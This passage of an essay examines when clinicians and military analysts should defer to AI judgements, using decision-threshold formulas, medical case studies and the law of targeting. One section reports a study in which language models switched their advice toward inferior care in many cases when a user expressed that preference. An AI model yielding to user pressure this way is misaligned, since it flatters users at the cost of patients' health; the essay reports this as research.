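A user should defer to the machine unless they know of a fact that removes or weakens the reason to rely on it. Philosophers call such facts *defeaters*. Some are evidence that the answer is wrong, such as a biopsy that finds no cancer when the program has diagnosed it. Others only undermine the support for the answer. If a clerk attached the wrong patient's name to a scan, the program's diagnosis may still be true, but the scan gives no reason to believe it.

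This rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests, because preemption is also conditional. Zagzebski's layperson defers only while they judge the expert more likely to be right than they are. Someone who accepts preemption can therefore also stop deferring to a skin-cancer program when someone gives it a picture of a burn, when auditors find that it misses tumours on dark skin, or when an equally good program gives a different answer. Each of these facts bears on whether the program is an authority on the case.

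Lange's rule differs from preemption mainly in letting users count their own evidence about the patient, but only if the system plausibly lacked it. A radiologist who sees the same shadow on the same scan and judges it harmless has no new evidence. Unless the radiologist is a comparably reliable authority, Lange's rule requires them to adopt the program's answer, just as preemption does. The rule also determines only whether to defer, whereas combining reasons should affect how confident a person is even when they side with the machine.

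Lange expects few current systems to qualify for deference by default. A system would need to stay accurate over time, be checked continually for reliability, and give users some way to notice when they shouldn't defer to it. Narrow programs for reading medical images come closest, which fits the evidence from breast screening.

### Calculating who is probably right

*Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (2025), a systematic review, notes that it is unclear how much weight an algorithm's suggestion carries when a physician disagrees with it. That weight can be calculated in a simple example. Suppose a patient is initially as likely as not to have a blood clot in the lung. The clinician is right 80 percent of the time, the machine is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent.

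In 18 of every 100 cases, the machine is right and the clinician is wrong (0.9 × 0.2). In 8, the clinician is right and the machine is wrong (0.8 × 0.1). When they disagree, then, the machine is right in 18 cases out of 26, or 69 percent. If *m* is the machine's accuracy and *c* is the clinician's,

odds that the machine is right = [*m* / (1 − *m*)] ÷ [*c* / (1 − *c*)].

Here that ratio is 9 to 4, or 2.25 to 1. The two agree in the other 74 cases, and they are right in 72 of those, or 97 percent.

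With these accuracies, a clinician who always adopted the machine's answer would be right 90 percent of the time, and so would one who weighed both answers, because the weighing would always favour the machine. But preemption loses information about which cases are uncertain. A clinician who ignored their own view would be 90 percent confident in every case. One who weighed both answers would be 97 percent confident when the answers agreed and 69 percent confident when they differed, and so would know which patients needed another test.

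Suppose that in cases like this one the clinician is right 97 percent of the time, perhaps because the patient has a rare condition in which the clinician specializes. If the machine's accuracy is still 90 percent, the probability that it is right when the two disagree falls to 22 percent. A person should therefore override a machine that is more accurate overall when the person is more accurate in the kind of case at hand.

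The 97 percent has to describe the clinician's record, not just how sure they feel. People are well *calibrated* if they are right 97 percent of the time when they feel 97 percent sure. If a clinician who feels that sure is right only 85 percent of the time, the machine has a 61 percent chance of being right. A clinician who keeps no record of past disagreements has no good way to know whether they are well calibrated. The machine's 90 percent also has to hold for cases of this kind. If the machine is less accurate on rare conditions too, its chance of being right is below 22 percent.

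Whether the clinician and the machine make independent errors matters just as much. Suppose they tend to misread the same blurred scans, so that both are wrong in 8 cases out of 100 instead of 2. When they disagree, the machine is now right 86 percent of the time, because the clinician shares most of its errors. When they agree, they are right only 91 percent of the time, hardly better than the machine alone. The same problem can arise among people. If the snipers and gunners in Ramos's firefight had already heard about the radio intercepts, their reports added less evidence than they seemed to.

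The example also assumes even odds that the patient has a clot. If only 1 patient in 100 has one, and the machine reports a clot where the clinician sees none, the machine has about a 2 percent chance of being right. This figure assumes that the machine and the clinician are each as accurate on patients with a clot as on those without.

Some disagreements have no single right answer. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. A program that performs about as well as human clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr. Parker would give none and monitor the patient closely, partly because the patient is stable and afraid of bleeding after bad experiences with these medicines. Clinical guidelines allow either choice.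 The program can compare the patient with many similar ones and Parker can listen to the patient, so they are prone to different errors.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that neither Parker nor the program should have an authority that makes the other's evidence irrelevant, and suggest that Parker might choose a short course of the drug. That would be a good decision only if a short course is good for the patient. Weighing both pieces of evidence does not require a compromise between the two treatments, and a compromise could expose the patient to bleeding without protecting them enough from another clot. The program's calculation can help with the factual parts of the dispute, such as how likely the patient is to bleed, but not with how bad a bleed would be for this patient compared with another clot.

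### Correlations and causes

Some philosophers would not count medical AI as an authority, however accurate it became. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, start from Popowicz's view that doctors' authority comes from their skill in a good method of inquiry. They argue that medicine's method is to form and test hypotheses to learn what causes illness and recovery. Machine learning searches large amounts of data for correlations and needs no theory of what it will find. They conclude that, as long as medicine seeks causes, AI is a useful tool that should be subject to the authority of medical practice.

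Yet doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they worked. London gives the examples of aspirin and lithium, a mood stabilizer. Funer (2022) points out in *The Deception of Certainty* that researchers still have only a rudimentary understanding of how lithium works. Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medicine tries to close such gaps, for example through randomized trials, rather than simply accepting them. They add that the mere fact that something works is a practical reason to accept it, not an epistemic one.

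Randomized trials are an awkward example for this argument, because a trial can show that a drug causes improvement without revealing how. Researchers can get the same limited causal knowledge about software. The MASAI trial, for example, measured the effect of AI-supported screening. The point about practical reasons is also doubtful for diagnosis. Unlike a drug, which works if patients get better, a diagnostic program works if its diagnoses are usually true, and that is a reason to believe them.

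The objection is much stronger against programs that recommend treatments. Suppose physicians reserve a powerful drug for their sickest patients, who often die despite it. A program trained on the records might correctly predict that patients on the drug are likely to die, but a physician who took them off it for that reason could kill them. Choosing a treatment requires knowing what would happen if the physician did something else, and a stable correlation can predict an outcome without showing that. A physician may therefore have good reason to defer to a program about whether a patient has a disease, but no reason to defer to the same program about which drug to give. The objection applies only partly to language models, because the text they learn from includes reports of trials and explanations of mechanisms.

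Funer's own concern is that physicians must be able to give reasons for their advice. In 2021, for instance, many patients had heard about rare side effects of COVID-19 vaccines and wanted to know what the figures meant for them. Funer argues that expertise enables a physician to advise such a patient, but that the advice is legitimate only if the patient could ask for the reasoning and assess it. A physician who knows only that a program recommends a drug and is usually right has good reason to believe the recommendation, but can't help patients work out whether their own circumstances should change it.

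### When a score outweighs the patient's word

Patients also have evidence, which people may ignore once a machine has given its answer. Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, examines software that US clinicians use to estimate the risk that a patient will misuse opioids. In July 2020, a hospital discharged a woman named Kathryn while she was still unwell, with a remark about "how high some risk scores are in your chart". Pharmacies turned her away too. Kathryn knew she had never misused drugs, but her word counted for less than the score.

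The scores came from NarxCare, which calculates them from patients' prescription records. Hundreds of health facilities and five of the six largest pharmacy chains use it, according to company figures in KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*. NarxCare's owner does not disclose how the system works. Pozzi's *Automated opioid risk scores* (2023) points out that patients and physicians therefore can't show that a high score has a cause other than drug misuse.

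Pozzi regards this as *testimonial injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for giving people less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice. Hummel replies that critics have to show that prejudice is involved rather than presume it. A physician who trusts software too readily is making a mistake, but not necessarily out of prejudice. If a score is more accurate than a patient's account, giving the account less weight may be justified. Pozzi agrees that physicians may disbelieve a patient for valid reasons, so much of the dispute depends on how accurate the scores are.

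An outside evaluation of a different opioid score, the health-records company Epic's, gives some reason for doubt. Among more than 700,000 patients, the score caught only about 8 percent of those who later overdosed or were diagnosed with opioid use disorder, according to Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*. But that figure doesn't measure how often a high score is wrong, which is what mattered to Kathryn.

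A patient's account would still have some value even if the score were fairly accurate, because patients know things that prescription records don't contain. Lange's exception for evidence the system lacked applies here. Most patients will deny misusing opioids whether or not they do, so a denial alone is weak evidence. An explanation the physician can check, such as two operations in one year at different hospitals, is much stronger evidence because a patient who isn't misusing opioids is far more likely to have one, but the physician will miss it if they end the conversation after seeing the score.

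Sometimes the patient's word is the best evidence available. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* describes a hypothetical patient who comes to an emergency department asking for help with suicidal thoughts. A model predicts a low need for urgent care because of an earlier diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, and staff refer the patient elsewhere. The old diagnosis doesn't show how the patient feels that day. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* (2024) proposes that physicians treat patients as "fellow workers" in interpreting a program's output, which would at least bring such evidence into the discussion. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (2026), Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that people can't meaningfully control a medical system if the way it operates leaves no room for what patients and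 clinicians know.

### An analyst who sees only the label

The driver of a truck carrying drainpipes can't tell a targeting program that they aren't rocket tubes. Someone else has to supply that evidence, and an intelligence analyst may be best placed to do it. But if the analyst's screen shows only a map marker labelled "rocket launcher, 96 percent", the analyst can't see the pipes to check.

Pozzi and van den Hoven (2023), in *Physicians' Professional Role in Clinical Care*, describe physicians in a similar position. If a program in an intensive care unit warns that a patient's circulation is about to fail, the physician has little time and no independent reasons to check the warning against, and would find it hard to justify ignoring it. Pozzi and van den Hoven call such a workplace an *artificial epistemic niche* and argue that people in one can become fully dependent on the system. Unlike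 the analyst, who has only the marker, the physician can at least examine the patient if time allows.

All of Lange's reasons for withholding deference require information that the marker doesn't provide:

| Reason to withhold deference | What the analyst would need |
|---|---|
| The case is outside the validated domain | The conditions in which engineers tested the program, and today's weather, terrain and traffic |
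| The program shows signs of unreliability | Reports of what earlier strikes actually hit |
| A comparable authority disagrees | A judgement from another analyst or sensor with separate information |
| The program lacked some evidence | The video itself, and local knowledge, such as a harvest that fills the road with trucks |

An analyst with no evidence besides the machine's output can only guess, so their accuracy in the disagreement formula is 50 percent. The formula then gives the probability that the machine is right as the machine's own accuracy. Because this analyst has nothing to combine with the output, the total evidence view and preemption lead to the same conclusion.

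The track-record argument supports deferring to a source that has proved more reliable, and an army that rarely learns what it hit may have no such proof. If nobody knows how often the program is right on roads like this one, the analyst should suspend judgement about the marker, however poor their own guess would be. An analyst who agrees only because of the marker also adds no confirmation, because an officer who sees "launcher" on the screen and then hears it from the analyst has received the same evidence twice.

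## How an estimate becomes a decision to treat or to strike

Even if the label "rocket launcher, 96 percent" is accurate, an officer deciding whether to fire must also weigh the harm of hitting something else against the harm of sparing a real launcher. Similarly, a 30 percent chance of cancer may justify taking a biopsy but not removing a lung.

### The cost of each mistake

A simple formula turns this comparison into a decision threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has a disease, or that a person is an enemy fighter. A decision-maker can act wrongly, by treating a healthy patient or striking a civilian, at a cost C_FP (for "false positive"). They can also wrongly fail to act, by leaving a sick patient untreated or sparing a fighter, at a cost C_FN ("false negative"). If correct decisions cost nothing, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and holding back has an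 expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Acting is better when its expected cost is lower, which is when

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If missing the disease is nine times worse than treating someone needlessly, the threshold for treating is a probability of 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. If striking a civilian is 99 times worse than sparing a fighter, the threshold for striking is 99 / (99 + 1), or 99 percent, so an officer with a 96 percent estimate should hold fire. Among people whose probability of being a fighter is exactly 99 percent, one in a hundred is still a civilian. Anyone who finds that rate intolerable must think striking a civilian is more than 99 times worse than sparing a fighter.

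The formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated, as Millard, Sperrin and colleagues point out in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025). They explain that drugs to prevent heart disease do little harm and so justify a low threshold, while major cancer surgery needs a high one. Programs often use a 50 percent threshold by default, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

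A program that makes fewer mistakes can therefore be the worse one to use. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. One program catches 60 of them and wrongly flags 20 healthy people, so it classifies 940 patients correctly. Another catches 90 and wrongly flags 150, so it classifies 840 correctly. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the first program's mistakes do as much harm as 380 false alarms (40 × 9 + 20), and the second's do as much as 240 (10 × 9 + 150).

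Often a third choice is to find out more. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived two probability thresholds. A physician should neither test nor treat below the lower one, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. In the nine-to-one example, suppose a test has 90 percent sensitivity and specificity and does a tenth as much harm as needless treatment. The physician should then test patients whose probability of disease is between about 2 and 44 percent. An officer who can send a second drone for a closer look has a similar choice.

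### Who chooses the costs

Somebody has to decide how bad each kind of error is, because records of past patients or vehicles don't contain that judgment. Sometimes researchers make it. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) is about programs that decide whether to offer a donated kidney to patients in the usual order or take it out of that sequence. In the main results, wrongly taking a kidney out of sequence counts as half as bad as wrongly keeping it in, so the program keeps a kidney in sequence if the probability that it belongs there is at least 67 percent. The researchers also reported six other ratios, with thresholds from 10 to 91 percent. A transplant service can therefore see what each ratio would do, but it still has to choose one on behalf of patients competing for the same kidneys.

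In other cases a panel decides how to weigh the possible errors. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Status Epilepticus* covers patients with prolonged seizures, whose families may withdraw life support if doctors predict a poor outcome. The panel, which included a patient representative, agreed that most people would consider a wrong prediction that led to a death far worse than a long period of uncertainty. It therefore required strong evidence before recommending any predictor, but recognized that values vary greatly and that some people dread prolonged dependence on machines.

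When a decision mainly affects one patient, that patient can set the ratio. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, derive a threshold for giving blood thinners to someone who has had a clot and may have another:

threshold risk of another clot = (patient's weight × risk of harm from the drug) / share of clots the drug prevents.

The weight is how bad the patient considers a serious bleed compared with another clot. Suppose, with invented figures, that the drug causes a serious bleed in 2 percent of patients and prevents 80 percent of clots. The threshold is then a 2.5 percent risk of another clot for a patient who considers the two equally bad, and 7.5 percent for one who considers a bleed three times as bad. If both patients have a 5 percent risk, the first should take the drug and the second should not, although their medical facts are identical.

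*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to measure such weights. In a *standard gamble*, a person chooses between living in poor health for certain and a gamble that results in either good health or death. The interviewer varies the odds until the person has no preference. If this happens when the chance of good health is 90 percent, the person values life in poor health at 90 percent of life in good health. These interviews take time, and the answers can change with the wording of the questions.

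Language models give recommendations even when nobody has measured anything. Yu, Healey and colleagues discuss a 14-year-old boy at the 10th percentile for height, for whom growth hormone might add a couple of centimetres or nothing. GPT-4 has a default answer, which users can influence by telling the model to take the view of the physician, the insurer or the parents. The default partly reflects the people whose feedback shaped the model. The feedback for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, came partly from about 40 contractors, who were not deciding which values should guide this boy's treatment.

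### The dispute over Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked cancer treatments for individual patients. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020) explain in *Ethics of medical AI* that oncologists at a New York cancer centre helped train the program, which sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (to consider) and red (not recommended). It ranked them by disease-free survival, so the list was the same whether a patient wanted as much time as possible or would have given up some of that time for fewer months of vomiting.

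The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall saw this as a threat to patients' autonomy. She argued that the values behind the ranking did not come from the patient, and that a ranked list might lead people to think the computer had found the right answer. In her view, the doctor could not fix this by discussing the patient's values afterwards, because by then the patient was only reacting to a list based on someone else's values. She wanted "value-flexible" programs that would rank treatments by each patient's goals.

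The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci made three objections in a reply, *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* He said Watson was machine learning and not AI, which has little bearing on whose values it used. He also argued that software able to process so much data is well placed to take individual values into account, probably better than an overworked oncologist. This may be true of future programs, but McDougall was asking for software that does this. Di Nucci's main objection was that Watson only gave advice. He argued that patients have a right to take part in the decision, but not in producing the medical evidence for it.

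That distinction would answer McDougall if Watson had reported only evidence, such as each treatment's survival rate and side effects. But ranking treatments requires a view about how much survival matters relative to everything else, so Watson's advice already contained part of the decision. Di Nucci and colleagues later acknowledged that Watson supported the doctor's decision partly by reaching its own, and that its role could range from little influence to full control. Di Nucci is right, however, that the problem predates computers, since human doctors also present patients with ranked options.

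Di Nucci also worried that including patients' values could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. A program could avoid this by showing its estimates for each treatment separately and then letting the doctor and patient see how the ranking changes with different weights. The patient would get a ranking based on their own values, and the doctor could still check the medical estimates.

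The studies that IBM used to promote Watson couldn't settle the dispute because they measured agreement with oncologists. In one, Watson agreed with the experts in 96.4 percent of lung cancers and 81 percent of colon cancers, but a case counted as agreement even if the experts' choice was only in Watson's amber category. Watson and the oncologists could agree perfectly even if both overlooked what a patient wanted. *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) suggests measuring *value-congruence* instead, which is how well the choice fits the patient's values. Researchers already use this measure for leaflets and other decision aids.

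### Programs that listen too little or too much

Patients can now tell a language model what they value, but the model may not use the information well. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two cases based on real clinical notes and added statements such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale from conservative to aggressive treatment. For some models, a quarter or more of the expected changes did not occur. The models also differed when no preferences were stated, with GPT-5.2 averaging 3.5 on the scale and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaging 2.

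The experiment used only two cases and had models rate their own aggressiveness, so it is weak evidence about how much recommendations usually change. A small change may also be correct if one treatment is clearly best. But the experiment shows that a sentence acknowledging the patient's wishes is poor evidence that those wishes affected the recommendation.

Models can also defer too much to users. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested models on 112 cases about the care of older people, with the user posing as the patient. By the fifth turn of the conversation, the models had switched their advice in 14.5 percent of cases when the user was neutral and in 45.3 percent when the user expressed a preference for inferior care. The results were nearly the same when the user posed as a caregiver.

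The threshold formula helps explain two mistakes a program could make. A patient's fear of bleeding should change the threshold for giving a blood thinner, but not the program's estimate of how likely a bleed is. A program that ignores the fear uses the wrong threshold. If it instead reports to a frightened patient that the drug wouldn't have helped anyway, its estimate is wrong and the patient can no longer make an informed choice.

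### Predicting what a patient would want

Some patients can't tell anyone their values because they are unconscious or have severe dementia. A relative usually has to judge what the patient would have chosen, and even close relatives make many mistakes. In *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, 41.8 percent of respondents misjudged how much their partner cared about choosing where to die.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts the history of a statistical alternative that the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. Large surveys would ask people which treatments they would want in various situations, and a model would then predict a patient's choice from traits such as age, education and religion. Starke and colleagues built a working version with data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025)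 reports that it predicted with up to 70.6 percent accuracy whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped, and did better than the person's partner.

That is better than the usual method, but 70.6 percent is not very high for a yes-or-no question. If 65 percent of people wanted resuscitation, a program that always answered yes would be right 65 percent of the time. Letting a person die who wanted to live is also a very different mistake from reviving a person who wanted to be left alone. So a prediction of someone's values needs a decision threshold too, and choosing it requires another value judgement.

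In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the more ambitious proposal of training a language model on a patient's writing and records. Such a model might capture reasons that a survey misses. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* replies that the model will be reliable if the records already contain relevant statements, such as views on life support or religious commitments. Otherwise, a model that imitates how someone writes may not predict what they would choose.

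Medical records can also be a poor guide to what patients want. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences matched the orders in their records only 30.2 percent of the time. A program trained on those orders might become very good at predicting what hospitals do to patients rather than what they want. Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can fully verify a prediction about a patient who never recovers. They propose testing programs on hypothetical cases with people who can still answer, and comparing the results with relatives' guesses. That seems the best test available, and it favours using a good predictor to advise the family rather than to make the decision.

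### The rules for an attack

In war, the attacker chooses the ratio, within limits set by law, and the people harmed by a mistaken strike do not. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) summarizes the main rules. Under the rule of *distinction*, an attacker may aim only at combatants and other fighters, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Under *proportionality*, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take all feasible *precautions*, such as checking the target and choosing weapons that will harm fewer civilians. Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires legal reviews of new weapons, adds that if there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat them as one.

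Software could help with part of each rule:

| Rule | What a program could estimate | What someone has to weigh |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher | Whether destroying a bridge would bring a definite military advantage at that time |
| Presumption of civilian status | The probability that a person is a civilian | How much doubt is too much |
| Proportionality | How many civilians a strike would probably kill | Whether that is excessive for the advantage |
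| Precautions | Which available weapon would harm the fewest civilians | How much delay or danger to soldiers is reasonable to spare civilians |

Distinction is closest to the classification tasks that machines do well, at least for tanks and launchers. Classifying people is harder, because a civilian loses protection by taking a direct part in the fighting, and a man carrying a box to a gun position may or may not be doing that.

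The presumption of civilian status resembles a high decision threshold, but the Protocol gives no percentage. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that militaries don't apply a single threshold of certainty when they choose targets. The formula can accommodate part of this objection, since the harm from failing to act is greater when a truck is speeding towards a barracks than when it is parked.

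But minimizing expected deaths would sometimes permit a shot that the presumption forbids. Suppose that sparing a suicide bomber would lead to 200 deaths and shooting a civilian would lead to one. By that calculation, a guard would have to shoot anyone with more than a 1 in 201 chance (about 0.5 percent) of being a bomber, including someone who was 99 percent likely to be a civilian. The presumption forbids this, however many lives are at stake. A weapon programmed only to minimize expected deaths would therefore break the law in some cases even if all its estimates were right.

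### Why lives have no fixed exchange rate

Proportionality is the hardest rule to turn into a formula because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's bombing of that country. It found the principle easy to state but hard to apply, because the comparison is often "between unlike quantities and values" (quoted by IWPR, a news organization). In its *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, the committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh civilian injuries against military advantage in the same way. It proposed judging an attack by the standard of a reasonable military commander, which leaves room for disagreement.

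Doctors also compare unlike things, such as months of life and nausea, but the patient can decide how to weigh them. No one can rightly do this in an attack, because the attacker is not entitled to decide how much the other side's civilians are worth, and the civilians would be unlikely to accept any value placed on their lives.

A fixed rate would also ignore circumstances. Destroying a bridge may be decisive the day before an enemy column crosses it but pointless a week later. If the law allowed ten civilian deaths for a senior officer, attackers might not try to avoid the first ten, although the duty to take precautions requires them to avoid even one death if they feasibly can. An enemy who knew the number could shield the officer by keeping eleven civilians nearby. The US military has at times required more senior approval for strikes expected to kill more than a set number of civilians,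 but a strike below that limit can still be unlawful.

### Fixing the values in advance

A defender of autonomous weapons can reply that commanders could make these judgements before a mission by setting the thresholds, the permitted targets and the acceptable harm, and the weapon would only apply them. This would respect Moor's condition that people keep control of basic goals and values. Officers could also choose the values calmly, with lawyers present, and anger or fear would not change them during the mission. Hospitals do something similar when they adopt a protocol.

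The reply works only if the people who set the values had the relevant kind of case in mind. On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge at the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. A passenger train came onto the bridge while the first bomb was in flight, and the bomb hit it. The bridge was still standing, so the crew aimed a second bomb at the other end and hit the train again. At least ten people died. The committee considered the bridge a legitimate target but was divided over whether the crew was reckless to drop the second bomb. According to Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?*, the second attack appears to have violated the duty to cancel or suspend an attack when the expected harm to civilians becomes excessive.

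If an autonomous weapon had carried out this mission under a rule allowing it to destroy the bridge when it expected no more than five civilian deaths, the rule would have permitted the first bomb, because the bridge looked empty. Before dropping the second, the weapon would have had to estimate how many more people would die in the already wrecked train. If it estimated four, it would have bombed again. But the planners who chose the limit of five would probably have been thinking of people whom any attack on the bridge would endanger, such as a family living beside it. They would not have been deciding whether to kill four passengers who could be spared if the aircraft returned after rescuers had cleared the train.

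In the formula, the planners would have set the loss from failing to act at the full value of destroying the bridge. Once the train was there, holding back would only have delayed the bridge's destruction, and the loss from that delay may have been very small. Engineers could program the weapon to consider waiting, but it would then need a value for how much a delay mattered to the campaign that day. If it calculated that value itself, it would be making part of the value judgement that the planners were supposed to have made.

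A human crew dropped both bombs, so the case doesn't show that people apply values better than machines do. A cruder rule, to stop the attack whenever anything moves onto the bridge, might have prevented the second strike. Such a rule is safe because it errs towards doing nothing, but a commander who followed it would miss targets, and an enemy could protect a bridge by parking a bus on it.

Patients who state their values in advance run into similar problems. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that advance directives, in which people record the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide, often fail to address the situation that arises. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

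Fixing values in advance is therefore safest when a case that doesn't fit them can wait for a person to decide. A request to renew a blood-pressure drug can usually wait until morning, and the strike on the bridge at Grdelica could perhaps have waited too. A ship's defences can't wait when a missile is approaching, so the people who program them have to get the values right beforehand.

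## Dividing cases between people and machines

A hospital can give a program authority over only the scans it handles well and send the rest to a person. This division helps only if the program and the person tend to make their mistakes on different cases.

In an invented example, a program and a clinician read the same 1,000 scans, 800 clear and 200 unclear. The program errs on 1 percent of the clear scans and 20 percent of the unclear ones. The clinician errs on 4 percent and 8 percent.

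| Who decides | Errors on 800 clear scans | Errors on 200 unclear scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Clinician alone | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| Program takes clear scans, clinician takes unclear ones | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| The same split, but the clinician errs on 15% of unclear scans | 8 | 30 | 38 |

The program and the clinician have equally good overall records, but dividing the scans between them halves the errors. The last row matters because clinicians may do worse on the cases a machine refers to them than they did when they read everything. If their error rate on the referred cases is 15 percent, the split still beats the original performance of either one alone, but more than half of the gain is lost. At 20 percent, the split is no better than the program alone.

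### When to refer a case

Referral has costs of its own, such as the clinician's time. A program should therefore send a case to a person when

(person's chance of error × cost of an error) + cost of referral < machine's chance of error × cost of an error.

The clinician errs on the unclear scans less often than the program does, by 12 percentage points, so referring one is worthwhile if the burden of referral is less than 12 percent of the harm from an error. If the clinician errs on 15 percent of them, the limit falls to 5 percent. The program should never refer the clear scans, even if doing so is no burden. When some errors are worse than others, as a missed cancer is worse than a needless biopsy, the rule should compare the expected harm from the clinician's mistakes with that from the program's, instead of their error rates.

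Computer scientists have studied programs that can decline to answer since at least 1970. Early versions assigned a fixed penalty to declining. If that penalty was a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, the program answered only when it was at least 90 percent confident. Unlike that rule, *learning to defer* also accounts for the likely mistakes of the person who receives the case. Madras and colleagues first framed this problem, according to *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025).

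Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave an influential method for training such a system. Each training example contains a case, the correct answer and the answer an expert gave. The program scores every possible diagnosis, and it also scores "defer" as if that were one more diagnosis. The scores add up to 1, and training adjusts them to minimize

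−log(score of the correct diagnosis) − *E* × log(score of "defer"),

where *E* is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if the expert was wrong. Training thus always raises the score of the correct diagnosis, and raises the score of "defer" only on cases like those the expert got right. With enough data, each score becomes proportional to the chance that the corresponding choice is right. If the program's best diagnosis has an 80 percent chance of being correct and the expert has a 92 percent chance, the scores are about 0.42 and 0.48, and the program defers.

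The expert may do well because they have information the program lacks, for instance from examining the patient. Even without that information, the program can still learn that experts do well on such cases.

A simpler approach is to train a diagnostic program first, estimate its confidence and the expert's, and let the more confident one decide. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when two groups of patients need different diagnostic rules and the program is too simple to learn both. If engineers train the program on everyone, it may learn a compromise that suits neither group. If they train it together with the rule for deferring to the expert, it can leave one group to the expert and learn the other group's rule properly.

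### A test on chest X-rays

Hospitals often buy diagnostic programs they can't retrain, so newer work leaves them unchanged and trains only a second program, the router, to assign cases. Until recently, researchers mostly tested routers on simulated doctors. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had checked for 14 conditions, both with and without a program's help.

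The program alone was right in 92.0 percent of judgements, radiologists alone in 91.9 percent and radiologists with the program's help in 92.3 percent. A router that could choose only between the program and an unaided radiologist did no better than the program alone. When Sun and colleagues added a third option, a radiologist who also sees the program's reading, accuracy rose to 97.5 percent, and the router sent 38.2 percent of judgements to a person.

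This large improvement didn't depend on spotting difficult X-rays, since a version of the router that received only the name of the condition also reached 97.5 percent. That version made the same choice for every patient checked for, say, a fracture, so a printed list of which reader handles which condition would have worked as well. To get enough data, the researchers also had to pool the answers of up to ten people and treat them as one radiologist. A hospital refers a scan to one doctor, who may be less accurate than the pool. The router also beat the alternatives on two larger collections of X-rays, but the researchers had to simulate the help that radiologists received in those tests.

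A Dutch team tested dividing breast screening cases between software and radiologists patient by patient. Their program, described in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), estimates the probability of cancer and how certain that estimate is. The team used half of a set of 41,469 old mammograms to choose the thresholds and the other half to test them. The program would have decided alone on the 38 percent of scans where its estimate was certain, and two radiologists would have read each of the others. With this division, screening would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 scans, compared with 6.7 under standard reading, and called back almost the same number of women. Software alone would have made 19 percent of the decisions to call a woman back. One of the researchers said most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

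### Cases the machine wrongly keeps

Dividing cases protects patients only if the machine refers the ones it would get wrong, and a machine can be confident and wrong. In the Dutch study, the program would have confidently dismissed one cancer that radiologists had found. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review, describes a trial in which a chatbot answered outpatients' questions and passed uncertain replies to a nurse. The chatbot failed to flag 6 of the 40 replies that reviewers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful, so nobody at the time would have known that those six needed a nurse.

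Published accuracy figures can also leave out what happens to the cases that a machine refers. In *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, a program's accuracy rose from 92.4 percent on all images to 98.2 percent after it referred the most uncertain 20 percent to a dermatologist. But the second figure covers only the images it kept. Together, the figures imply that the program misclassified about 31 percent of the images it referred. The combined accuracy of the program and the dermatologist depends on how many of the referred images the dermatologist gets right, which the simulation didn't measure.

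The right division also varies from place to place. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* found that letting a program handle the cases it classified with high confidence would have reduced radiologists' workload by 20 percent at one centre, 10 percent at another and not at all at a third.

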